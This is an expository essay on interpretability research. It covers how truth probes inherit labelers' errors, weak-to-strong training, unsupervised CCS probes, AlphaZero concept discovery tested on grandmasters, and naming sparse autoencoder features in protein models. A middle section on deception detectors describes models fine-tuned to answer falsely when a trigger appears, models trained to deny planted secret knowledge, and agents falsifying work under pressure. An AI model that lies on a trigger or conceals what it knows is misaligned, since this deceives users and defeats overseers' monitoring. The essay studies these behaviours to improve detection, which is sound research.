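For example, suppose a probe reads two activations from a language model. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 3 for statements the labeler would believe and −3 for ones they would reject. The labeler thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia.

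| Statement | Truth | Labeler's belief | Activations | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | true | true | (1, 3) | 20 |
| Paris is the capital of Spain | false | false | (−1, −3) | −20 |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | true | false | (1, −3) | −16 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | false | true | (−1, 3) | 16 |

If the training data contain only easy statements like the first two, subtracting the averages gives the concept vector (2, 6), with a cut-off of 0. This probe is perfect on easy statements but wrong about both Australian ones. On hard statements of this kind, its AUC would be 0. The weights (1, 0) would classify all four statements correctly, but both sets of weights fit the easy labels equally well. The labeler's belief gets more weight only because that activation varies more. If the sizes of the two activations were swapped, the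 same method would classify all four statements correctly.

If the labeler also labels hard statements and gets 20 out of 100 wrong in this way, a probe for belief will fit the labels better than a probe for truth, as with the labelers who missed the stripes on distant birds. If someone who knows the answers labels those 20 statements instead, the probe for truth will fit better. A few verified statements that most people get wrong can therefore be more useful than many easy ones.

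### Probes trained on easy questions

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes still identify the truth when a model's answers are wrong. They wrote 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and gave each question both a correct answer and an answer based on a wrong rule. For example, when the question is whether a city is the capital of its region, the wrong rule is to answer yes if the city is the region's largest. They further trained (fine-tuned) eight language models on each set to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow the wrong rule when it contained "Bob".

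They then trained probes on Alice's prompts with the easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on Bob's prompts with the hardest quarter. Difficulty depended on the subject. An addition was harder if the smaller number was larger, and a question about a city was harder if the city had fewer inhabitants.

The best method, a form of logistic regression, had an average AUC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers had an AUC of 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts had an AUC of 0.87. The probes trained on easy questions recovered 75% of the gap between these two. When the training and test questions did not differ in difficulty, probes recovered 89%.

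Probes in the middle layers continued to track the correct answer, but probes in later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Alice's prompts could not have revealed this difference, because the model's answer to them was the correct one. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer in which a probe did nearly as well as in the best layer, which requires no labels for hard questions.

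This is good evidence that a probe trained on easy questions can work on harder ones, but weaker evidence that a probe can find the truth when its labeler holds false beliefs. The probes could have learned to predict the model's own output instead of the truth, but Bob's name never appeared in their training data. A language model trained on human writing may represent what people believe about every question, even without a name in the prompt. Fine-tuning had also taught the models to answer correctly in Alice's prompts, which may have made the truth easier to find.

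Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used school and college questions instead of planted errors. They tested Meta's Llama-2-70b on hard questions after giving it easy examples, hard examples or none. Their measure is

(score with easy examples − score with none) / (score with hard examples − score with none)

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap. Across four datasets and six human measures of difficulty, such as grade level and the number of reasoning steps, easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. They recovered less when the difference in difficulty was very large. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

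Training probes on easy questions can work better than training them on hard ones when the hard ones are difficult to label. Hase and colleagues trained linear probes on deliberately corrupted labels, with twice the error rate for hard questions as for easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, the probes trained on easy questions did better on hard test questions than the probes trained on hard questions. Such error rates are realistic, since even people with or working toward a PhD get as many as 40% of some specialized physics questions wrong.

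A labeler who knows only third-grade science can supply useful training data for college questions. But the test questions all had known answers, so a probe that had learned "what textbooks say" would have scored as well as one that had learned "what is true". Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. They also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions before.

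Results on chess puzzles were less encouraging. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on puzzles with low Elo ratings, which measure how hard a puzzle is for people. The models improved on easy puzzles and on some moderately harder than those in training. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as without the training, or slightly worse.

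### Strong models trained on a weak model's labels

In their main experiments, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a language model about as capable as GPT-2 as a labeler that answers every question and gets many wrong. They fine-tuned it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on its answers. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels, which was more accurate than the weak model. They then measured how much of this gap in accuracy the strong model closed when trained on the weak model's answers.

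On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share was close to zero with the weakest labelers but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size. The share was about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

Most of these experiments changed the strong model itself, but one trained only linear probes on DINO, an image network trained on unlabeled photographs. The labeler was AlexNet, which classified 56.6% of the images correctly. A probe trained on AlexNet's labels classified 64.2% correctly, and one trained on correct labels classified 74.9% correctly. The first probe was more accurate than its labeler, but it closed only 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet and the probe trained on correct labels.

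How much more accurate a probe can be than its labeler depends on whether it can predict the labeler's errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this by labeling a set of science questions with probes that could read only some of a model's activations. A student probe that could read all the activations could reproduce these labels exactly, including the mistakes, and it was little more accurate than the labelers. The researchers then replaced the labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to give the same accuracy. This time the student was much more accurate than its labels, as we would expect from the effects of random errors on concept vectors.

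An extreme test added a sentence to each prompt that stated the weak model's answer and asked the strong model what it thought. Because the strong model could now copy the labeler perfectly, it recovered only 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% without the sentence. A training method that rewards the strong model for being confident in its own answers, even against the labels, had recovered about 80% of the gap on the original tasks, but it recovered less than 5% when the prompt included the weak model's answer.

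These results support the concern about human simulators, because people's false beliefs are often predictable. Someone who knows that many people mistake Australia's largest city for its capital can predict their wrong answer. In the main experiments, stronger models copied fewer of the weak model's errors. But they had not been trained to predict a small language model, whereas training on human writing teaches a model much about what people say and believe. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues therefore warn that their results may be too optimistic about human labelers.

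Later theoretical work also attributes the main limits to the labeler and the training objective. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the strong model's error and advises against training that model so long that it overfits the weak labels.

### Searching for truth without labels

If the labeler's beliefs are the problem, it might be better to train a probe without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

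CCS first turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

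loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would meet that condition, so the loss has a second term, which is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, it is 0.25.

On ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. CCS also stayed accurate when a prompt began with wrongly answered questions. Such prompts lowered the accuracy of answers from UnifiedQA, one of the models, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

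The method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". A probe that gets every statement wrong can have the same loss as one that gets every statement right. Burns, Ye and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test labels, although they also describe a way to choose that in principle needs no labels.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found a more serious problem. They proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an odd number of letters, and the reverse for all other questions. Both terms of the loss would be zero, yet the probe would reveal nothing about the answers. The proof doesn't establish that a linear probe could express every such property or that training would find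 it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

In the first experiment, they applied CCS to pairs of texts that described a movie review as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of both texts. The probes no longer did better than guessing on the reviews, and many of them separated the two words perfectly. In the second experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

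Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a direction that recorded only the word "Banana" would have given them the same probability and could not have produced this result. The activations must also have contained a combination of the word and the proposed answer, much as the color of an Othello disc combines its owner with whose turn it is. Similarly, Farquhar and colleagues caution that the second probe may only detect whether the proposed answer matches the word Alice used, rather than represent her opinion.

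They also tested the effect of an opinion that the prompt didn't state for each question. Alice's earlier answers showed that she always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer she would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the weakness to CCS's assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference left between the texts once the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" is removed. In the tests by Mallen and colleagues, CCS recovered 54% of the gap when it trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when it trained on all the questions. Training on unlabeled hard questions should have been its main advantage, but it did not help. However, CCS rarely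 followed the model's false output.

Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. In the first two, the distracting feature was random, so correct labels could rule it out. Labels can't do this when the distracting feature is a belief that the labeler shares.

### Lying or mistaken?

Recent probes are often meant to detect lies or deception instead of falsehood. These probes need a different kind of label, because a model that repeats a common myth may be mistaken rather than lying. To label its statement as a lie, a labeler has to know what the model takes to be true.

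Probes can reach high accuracy once a study has settled on its labels. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments that language models had written about factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models but exceeded 90% accuracy on larger models trained to reason. The researchers repeatedly removed the directions they had found and searched again, identifying between 20 and nearly 100 directions that separated the two kinds of argument. With so many, it is hard to tell which reflect deception and which reflect other differences between the arguments.

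Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. One difficulty is that a model may have learned to give false answers as a reflex in response to a cue, just as an opossum misleads predators by playing dead without reasoning about what they believe.

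According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), the creators of the benchmark Liars' Bench fine-tuned models to answer true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt began with a trigger, such as a man's first name or a formal greeting. The models answer correctly without the trigger, which suggests that their wrong answers are lies. But Smith and colleagues point out that the training might instead teach a model that the trigger changes which answer is right, in which case the label "lie" would be wrong. Researchers can test for this by changing what the user seems to believe and checking whether the model's behavior changes, but that takes much more work than comparing an answer with an answer key.

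Role-play creates another ambiguity. One honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who hides a security incident from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. An actor who plays a liar isn't trying to deceive the audience, so it is unclear whether this response counts as deception.

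Prompts may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. In the honesty benchmark, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always worked. A researcher who compared Gemini's claim to be Qwen with its usual answer would label the claim a lie, although Gemini may have believed it.

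Some researchers take their labels from a model's written reasoning, which can make an intention to mislead explicit. But these labels leave out any deception that the model doesn't write about. Because the omissions aren't random, a probe trained on these labels may learn to detect talk of deception rather than deception itself.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, avoided part of the problem by planting the knowledge themselves. In one case, they trained a model to write replies suited to a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. Because the researchers knew the secret, they could score methods for uncovering it. The most effective methods involved supplying the first words of an answer and letting the model complete it, which didn't require looking inside the network. Planting knowledge makes it easier to label what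 a model knows, but the model's denial may still be an automatic response learned in training.

The training data also determine what existing detectors measure. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception and finds that they differ most in their training data. One was trained on a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answers "yes" and "no", while the largest training set has 129,776 responses. Some probes that their developers present as deception detectors are in effect trained to detect lies.

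*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) provides a real case of two targets that coincide in training. In its experiments, the model has to report one bit of information to a user who claims to be its ally or its rival. The prescribed answer is true for allies and false for rivals. Truth probes trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC near zero on conversations with rivals, as we would expect from the example about Australia. Probes trained on both kinds reached an AUC of 1, so the activations still contained the correct answer, but the first probes had learned the prescribed one. Adding conversations with rivals worked because the researchers knew the correct bit in every conversation, whereas labelers of a hard question would not know the answer.

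A probe may succeed even without activations from the model it judges. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on records of Gemini carrying out tasks under pressure, some of which contain behavior judged to be falsification. The activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed these records. The falsification probe had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the positive records at a false alarm rate of 2% on neutral turns, and 18.9% at a rate of 1%. Because the activations reflect how GLM processed the text, they can't directly show what Gemini believed or intended. The probe must have learned what falsification looks like to a reader, which may be close to what the judge was labeling.

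## AlphaZero: chess concepts found without labels and taught to grandmasters

A chess program that is stronger than any person may distinguish positions in ways that no player has named. Even the most skilled labeler couldn't label positions for such a concept, whereas someone labeling hard statements at least knows what "true" means. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this coverage limit. Earlier work had probed AlphaZero for concepts that people listed in advance. Schut and colleagues instead searched its activations for concepts without using labels, then tested whether four of the world's best players could learn them.

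### Chosen and rejected lines of play

AlphaZero combines its network with a search that tries out moves and replies, explores the promising ones further, and ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assume that this preference usually has a reason, and that the reason is visible in the activations. If the preferred line gives White's pieces more room, for example, some direction in activation space should have higher values along that line than along a rejected one. If the line is preferred because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, the values should be lower. The researchers left out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

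Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after *t* moves of a rejected one. For each concept, the method finds the vector v that minimizes

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every *t* up to the end of the line.

Here v · z is the weighted sum that a linear probe computes. Minimizing the sum of the absolute weights sets most of them to zero. The constraints need some margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy all of them.

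In a made-up network with two activations, the chosen line passes through (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and the rejected line passes through (1, 1) and then (2, 3). Subtracting the rejected line from the chosen line at each step gives (2, 0) and (2, −1). If v must give each difference a score of at least 1, the smallest solution is (0.5, 0). The second activation gets no weight because the first is enough to separate the lines.

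The full method also uses rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line one or more moves later. A vector that separates the chosen line from all the rejected lines is less likely to reflect an accidental difference or a mixture of several ideas.

Finding such a vector proves very little, though, because a layer has 16,384 activations and some vector will nearly always satisfy even several hundred constraints. The researchers acknowledge that many of their vectors represent known concepts or apply to only one position, so identifying new concepts that apply more widely depends mostly on the filters.

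### Where to look and what to keep

Schut and colleagues started with positions from AlphaZero's own games and kept those where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. That gap means the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. The disagreements probably come from something AlphaZero learned late in training.

To choose the layers, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. They compared the rank of the two sets of activations, which is the number of independent directions each set spans. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters', a difference of about 5%. In layer 23, which helps to choose the move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. On the raw board, the grandmasters' games had the slightly higher rank, 730 against 728,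 so the researchers conclude that a greater variety of positions in AlphaZero's games does not explain the difference.

This is weak evidence of superhuman knowledge, because rank counts a direction even if the activations barely vary along it or it doesn't help to win games. A program that moved at random would also reach positions that grandmasters never see, and its games might have a high rank. This might not be visible in the raw board positions, because strange positions use the same pieces and squares as ordinary ones.

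The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where it separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that picked the teacher's move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to match the teacher's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. According to the paper, the rule for choosing the student removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

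As a control, the researchers also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved its play on the concept's prototypes much less than training on prototypes did. Fifty passes over a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that had taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. But training on prototypes also improved the student's play on random positions more than training on random positions did. The student apparently learned something general from the prototypes along with the concept, perhaps because they are unusually instructive positions.

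The second filter tests for novelty. From each set of games, the researchers took *k* directions that describe its activations, found the combination closest to v, and measured the squared distance that remained:

novelty = squared distance using human games − squared distance using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

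A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the vector better, even if the difference is as small as that between distances of 0.40 and 0.39. AlphaZero's games may also have an advantage because the vectors came from positions in those games. Running a familiar concept such as "passed pawn" through the same filter would show how large this advantage is. Humans may also know a concept that is missing from their games, since a grandmaster can understand an idea but avoid it because it is hard to carry out under time pressure.

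### Four grandmasters

The four players had ratings between 2600 and 2800, and each had held a world championship title of some kind. They first chose a move in four puzzles for each concept. Then they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's lines, but they got no explanation in words and weren't told which puzzles belonged together. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. The paper says that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this counts the first set twice, and each player solved between 24 and 31 different puzzles.

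| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper prints the changes for the third and fourth players as 16 and 6 points, but its own counts give 17 and 9.

The two tests used different puzzles, so the second set might have been easier. But the puzzles were split between the sets at random, so any difference in difficulty is due to chance, which statistics can allow for. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. If it measures variation across concepts, it should be at least 0.32, given eight gains, three ties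 and two losses that produce a net gain of 11 puzzles.

At 0.32 the gain would still be 2.7 standard errors from zero, which would rarely happen by chance. A cruder test that counts only the direction of each change gives weaker evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, 8 or more of the 10 changes would be gains about 5.5% of the time.

### A concept that went well and one that didn't

The paper describes one concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position and restrict the opponent's plans. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, where it provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The only gain is a slightly weaker black king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, 9 points for 6 by the textbook count. White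 is better after this sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, but lost if it is still on its original square.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed this too, and after seeing the line called the queen move "useful" and the pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common.

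The player went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles on this concept to solving 2 of 4. A player with a constant 25% chance of solving each puzzle would improve by two or more puzzles about one time in ten, so we would expect one or two such gains among 13 concepts from luck alone.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, in which AlphaZero puts space ahead of material. Strong players have words for this trade and have seen many openings that give up a pawn for more active pieces, so a missing word can't be the whole problem. The difficult part is probably recognizing the positions where the trade is worth making.

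The player may also have learned the concept but been unlucky on the puzzles. If the lesson raised the chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 50% for every concept, then with four puzzles before and four after, the score would still fail to rise for about four or five of the 13 concepts. In the study it failed to rise for five. This is what we would expect if all 13 concepts were equally learnable, so the results can't show which ones are beyond a grandmaster.

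### Were the concepts new to the players?

The Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* uses the bishop puzzle to object that a player can know a concept and still miss the move. Provoking a pawn move to weaken the king is a familiar idea, but here its value depends on seeing the queen sacrifice several moves later. The post suggests that the grandmasters may have missed such moves because they calculate less well than AlphaZero, not because they lacked the concept. It also offers a simpler reason to provoke the pawn move, since doing so makes Black's usual pawn advance on that side of the board less effective.

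Another possibility is that the players learned what kind of answer to expect. In one puzzle, most players would continue their attack by capturing on h5, but AlphaZero pulls the queen back and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. After a dozen solutions like that, a player might start to distrust the obvious move. Suppose AlphaZero's move is always among the three a grandmaster considers, and the grandmaster's first choice is right 25% of the time. If the grandmaster rejects the first choice and picks one of the other two at random, the success rate rises to 37.5%. That would account for more than half of the observed gain without anyone learning a concept.

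Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players in this way, but think top players are less susceptible because they routinely look for non-obvious moves. The study can't show whether priming occurred, because it had no control group and counted only AlphaZero's move as correct. If another move was nearly as good, a player who switched to AlphaZero's choice would have gained a point without playing better chess.

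The test of the student network had a control that the grandmaster study lacked. Each grandmaster could have seen AlphaZero's lines for two concepts, then taken the second test on those two and two others. If scores had risen equally on the untaught concepts, the players would have learned a general attitude rather than the concepts themselves. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) made a similar comparison, between groups that could learn a counterintuitive strategy from an AI and groups made up only of people. It also measured how often participants described the strategy in writing. The grandmasters wrote down their thinking at every stage, so a judge who didn't know which stage each note came from could have checked the notes for AlphaZero's ideas.

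Some of the ideas may not have been new to every player. According to the Lichess post, the four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's games for the earlier probing work, and other players had studied its published games. Press and Golubev mention that chess masters singled out AlphaZero's habit of advancing its rook's pawn to h6 to hem in a castled king. The masters described this idea without looking inside the network.

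### Describing a new concept in old terms

To interpret the concept from the bishop puzzle, Schut and colleagues built a graph linking AlphaZero's concepts to ones with labels from Stockfish's scoring terms and the Strategic Test Suite. They discuss two links, to "space" and "recapture", and suggest that the plans gain space and win material back later. Such a graph can only relate a new concept to concepts that someone has already named, so the coverage limit that the search avoided applies again when people try to describe what it found.

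Schut and colleagues fairly reply that any description in words will resemble existing concepts, so familiar words do not show that the concept itself is familiar. They add that a truly new concept may need a new term. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) extends this proposal to AI in general. But if descriptions are not evidence against a concept's novelty, they also can't be used to show that it is new.

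A sorting task would avoid the problem. Researchers could mix puzzles from several concepts and ask players to group them, as the physics students in the first section grouped mechanics problems. If players grouped the puzzles by concept vector after seeing AlphaZero's lines but not before, they would have learned the distinction, whatever they called it.

AlphaZero may also mostly use familiar concepts in unfamiliar places. Schut and colleagues conjecture that people learn which concepts usually matter in which positions, while AlphaZero formed these associations on its own. Press and Golubev's work gives this some support, although it concerns positions from master games and the engine Stockfish rather than AlphaZero. They had language models write short rules that hold after the engine's best move but not after a weaker one. Most of the rules were about ordinary matters such as extra material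 or a dangerous passed pawn. They then scored each rule on unseen positions, including some reached by following the good line for several moves and then losing the advantage, where a rule like "Black has a pawn on d6" usually fails.

For each position, Press and Golubev's method selected up to three rules from a model's list. The best model's rules scored 0.30 on average, where 1 is perfect. When they instead used the test results to pick the single best rule for each position from those selected across all eight models, the average was 0.66. Picking with hindsight also favors rules that scored well by luck, so 0.66 is too high. Still, a good part of the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the right familiar idea for the position.

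### Where the experts were still needed

The search used no chess labels, but the final test needed some of the strongest players in the world. A club player who improved might only have learned something every grandmaster knows, and a grandmaster could still succeed where a club player failed. Schut and colleagues chose champions because they were the people most likely to understand AlphaZero's ideas. The test can therefore confirm only concepts slightly beyond what the best players know. It can't distinguish a concept far beyond their understanding from a meaningless vector that passed the filters.

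The student network, an older version of AlphaZero, sets a similar limit earlier. A concept is kept only if the student can learn it from a few examples, so one that takes long experience to learn would probably be discarded before any grandmaster saw it.

Experts also often disagree with each other. Press and Golubev asked 15 titled players which of two explanations better accounted for the difference between two positions. Two players who judged the same question agreed 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Puzzles avoid this problem because solutions can be checked against an answer key, but in the grandmaster study AlphaZero supplied the answers.

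Nobody appears to have repeated the grandmaster study. The closest follow-up, *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024), compares chosen and rejected lines in Leela Chess Zero. Poupart trained a sparse autoencoder to separate what two lines share from what distinguishes them. The hand-picked features in the paper seem to concern protecting pieces and threatening with a rook, ideas that any club player would recognize. A probe using all the features to tell chosen lines from rejected ones had a precision of 58% and a recall of 57%, only a little better than guessing if the two kinds were about equally common. Poupart did not test whether players could learn from the features, and thinks people may still be needed to interpret them, especially where this takes expert knowledge.

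Later papers have nonetheless cited the grandmaster result with more confidence than it supports. Hewitt and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the AlphaZero study, write that the concepts were "alien, but learnable". Lin and colleagues cite the study as an example of machine-specific concepts that transfer to people. Schut and colleagues describe their own study as preliminary and a proof of concept in an abstract on their research group's website.

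AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and the players' individual answers are private, so outsiders can't rerun the search or reanalyze the results. But the puzzles are public, so other researchers could give both sets to strong players who never see AlphaZero's lines and measure how much scores rise with practice alone.

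## Sparse autoencoder features: who names what is found without labels

The search for new concepts in AlphaZero started from individual positions and produced one vector at a time. A sparse autoencoder also works without labels, but it splits a layer's activations into thousands of features at once. After training, someone has to study the inputs that activate each feature to work out what it responds to and name it. The labeler's knowledge therefore matters after the search instead of before it.

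### How training produces features

The first half of a sparse autoencoder, the encoder, turns a layer's activations x into a much longer list of feature values f₁, f₂ and so on. None of the values is negative, and most are zero. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, d₁, d₂ and so on. The second half, the decoder, uses these directions to rebuild the activations:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

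where b is a constant vector. In the basic version, which Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, use on a protein model, training minimizes

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second pushes feature values toward zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest values and set the rest to zero.

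The sparsity penalty can create features that the network doesn't use. Suppose a bird network adds (1, 0) to its activations for a striped wing and (0, 1) for a bird close to the camera, so a close striped bird is at (1, 1). Two features, one for each property, can rebuild this point exactly with values that add up to 2. A single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) can do the same with a value of 1.41, which lowers the penalty. If many photographs show close striped birds and the autoencoder has spare features, training will favor a feature for the combination, although the network handles the two properties separately.

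### Names written by language models

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained autoencoders on ESM-2, a language model that reads proteins as strings of amino acids. For each layer, an autoencoder turned 320 activations into 10,240 features. Simon and Zou had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, name 1,200 of these features. For each feature, they showed Claude about 40 proteins that activated it to different degrees, along with database information about each protein. Claude wrote a description, then used it to predict how strongly new proteins would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and measured activations was 0.72.

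That is a good result for names written without a biologist, but the test was fairly easy. Simon and Zou left out features for which they couldn't find 20 strongly activating proteins, and some of these were probably hard to name. Claude also had database information about the new proteins, which included only about ten that didn't activate the feature, picked at random. Suppose a feature responds to 1% of all proteins, and its name fits those plus another 4%. Four out of five proteins that fit the name would not activate the feature, but the test would usually miss this because only about 4% of random inactive proteins would fit the name.

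A feature's name may also fit only some of the data. Evo 2 is a language model for DNA, and its developers linked one autoencoder feature to prophages, which are viral DNA inside a bacterium's genome. According to *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, the feature responds cleanly to them in some genomes, but in others its signal is noisy or it responds to unrelated DNA.

A language model that must describe every feature will also describe the meaningless ones. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents wrote detailed biological descriptions for all 16,384 features of an autoencoder trained on a newer protein model, ESMC. The paper gives the sizes of eleven categories, which together contain 16,113 features. If each feature has only one category, at most 271 are left for any other category, such as "unknown".

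*RumiFold* (2026) applied a stricter test to another autoencoder with 16,384 features, also trained on ESMC's activations. Only 21.3% of the features in use matched an annotation in the protein database Swiss-Prot well enough to get a label. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5 can describe things Swiss-Prot has no term for, and the stricter test counts a missing annotation as a negative. But this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

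Checking names more carefully is practical when there are fewer of them. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) first select the few dozen features that a particular classifier needs, and name them last. Language-model agents can then test each name by generating or editing images, for instance by changing an object's color to see whether the feature still responds. The usual shortcut is to have an image-text model pick the closest phrase. Stammer and colleagues say this tends to miss where a concept ends. They still want a person to review the names, partly because a classifier may use a well-named feature for the wrong reason.

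### Protein features and the biologists' vocabulary

Biologists have far fewer names for parts of proteins than an autoencoder has features. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that one curated database had only about 350 short motifs as of 2025, because identifying a motif takes slow laboratory work. Simon and Zou used a broader vocabulary of 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot. They matched a feature to a concept if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.5. In the best layer, 2,548 of the 10,240 features passed. The matches covered at most 143 concepts per layer, and fewer than 20% of the features across the layers received Swiss-Prot labels.

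These shares depend on the scoring rule. One feature responds to two amino acids in a domain (a distinct section of a protein) hundreds of amino acids long. It never responds to the wrong domain, but it marks only 1.1% of the right one, which would give it an F1 score of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature responded anywhere inside it, which raises this feature's score to 1.

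Naming a feature after the database term it matches is sensible, but it gives a feature for one small part of a domain the name of the whole domain. Setlur and colleagues show four features in ESM-2 that all match the same domain in InterPro, a database that combines several others. The features respond to different parts of the domain and usually don't overlap, so the database's term is correct for all four but too broad to describe any of them precisely.

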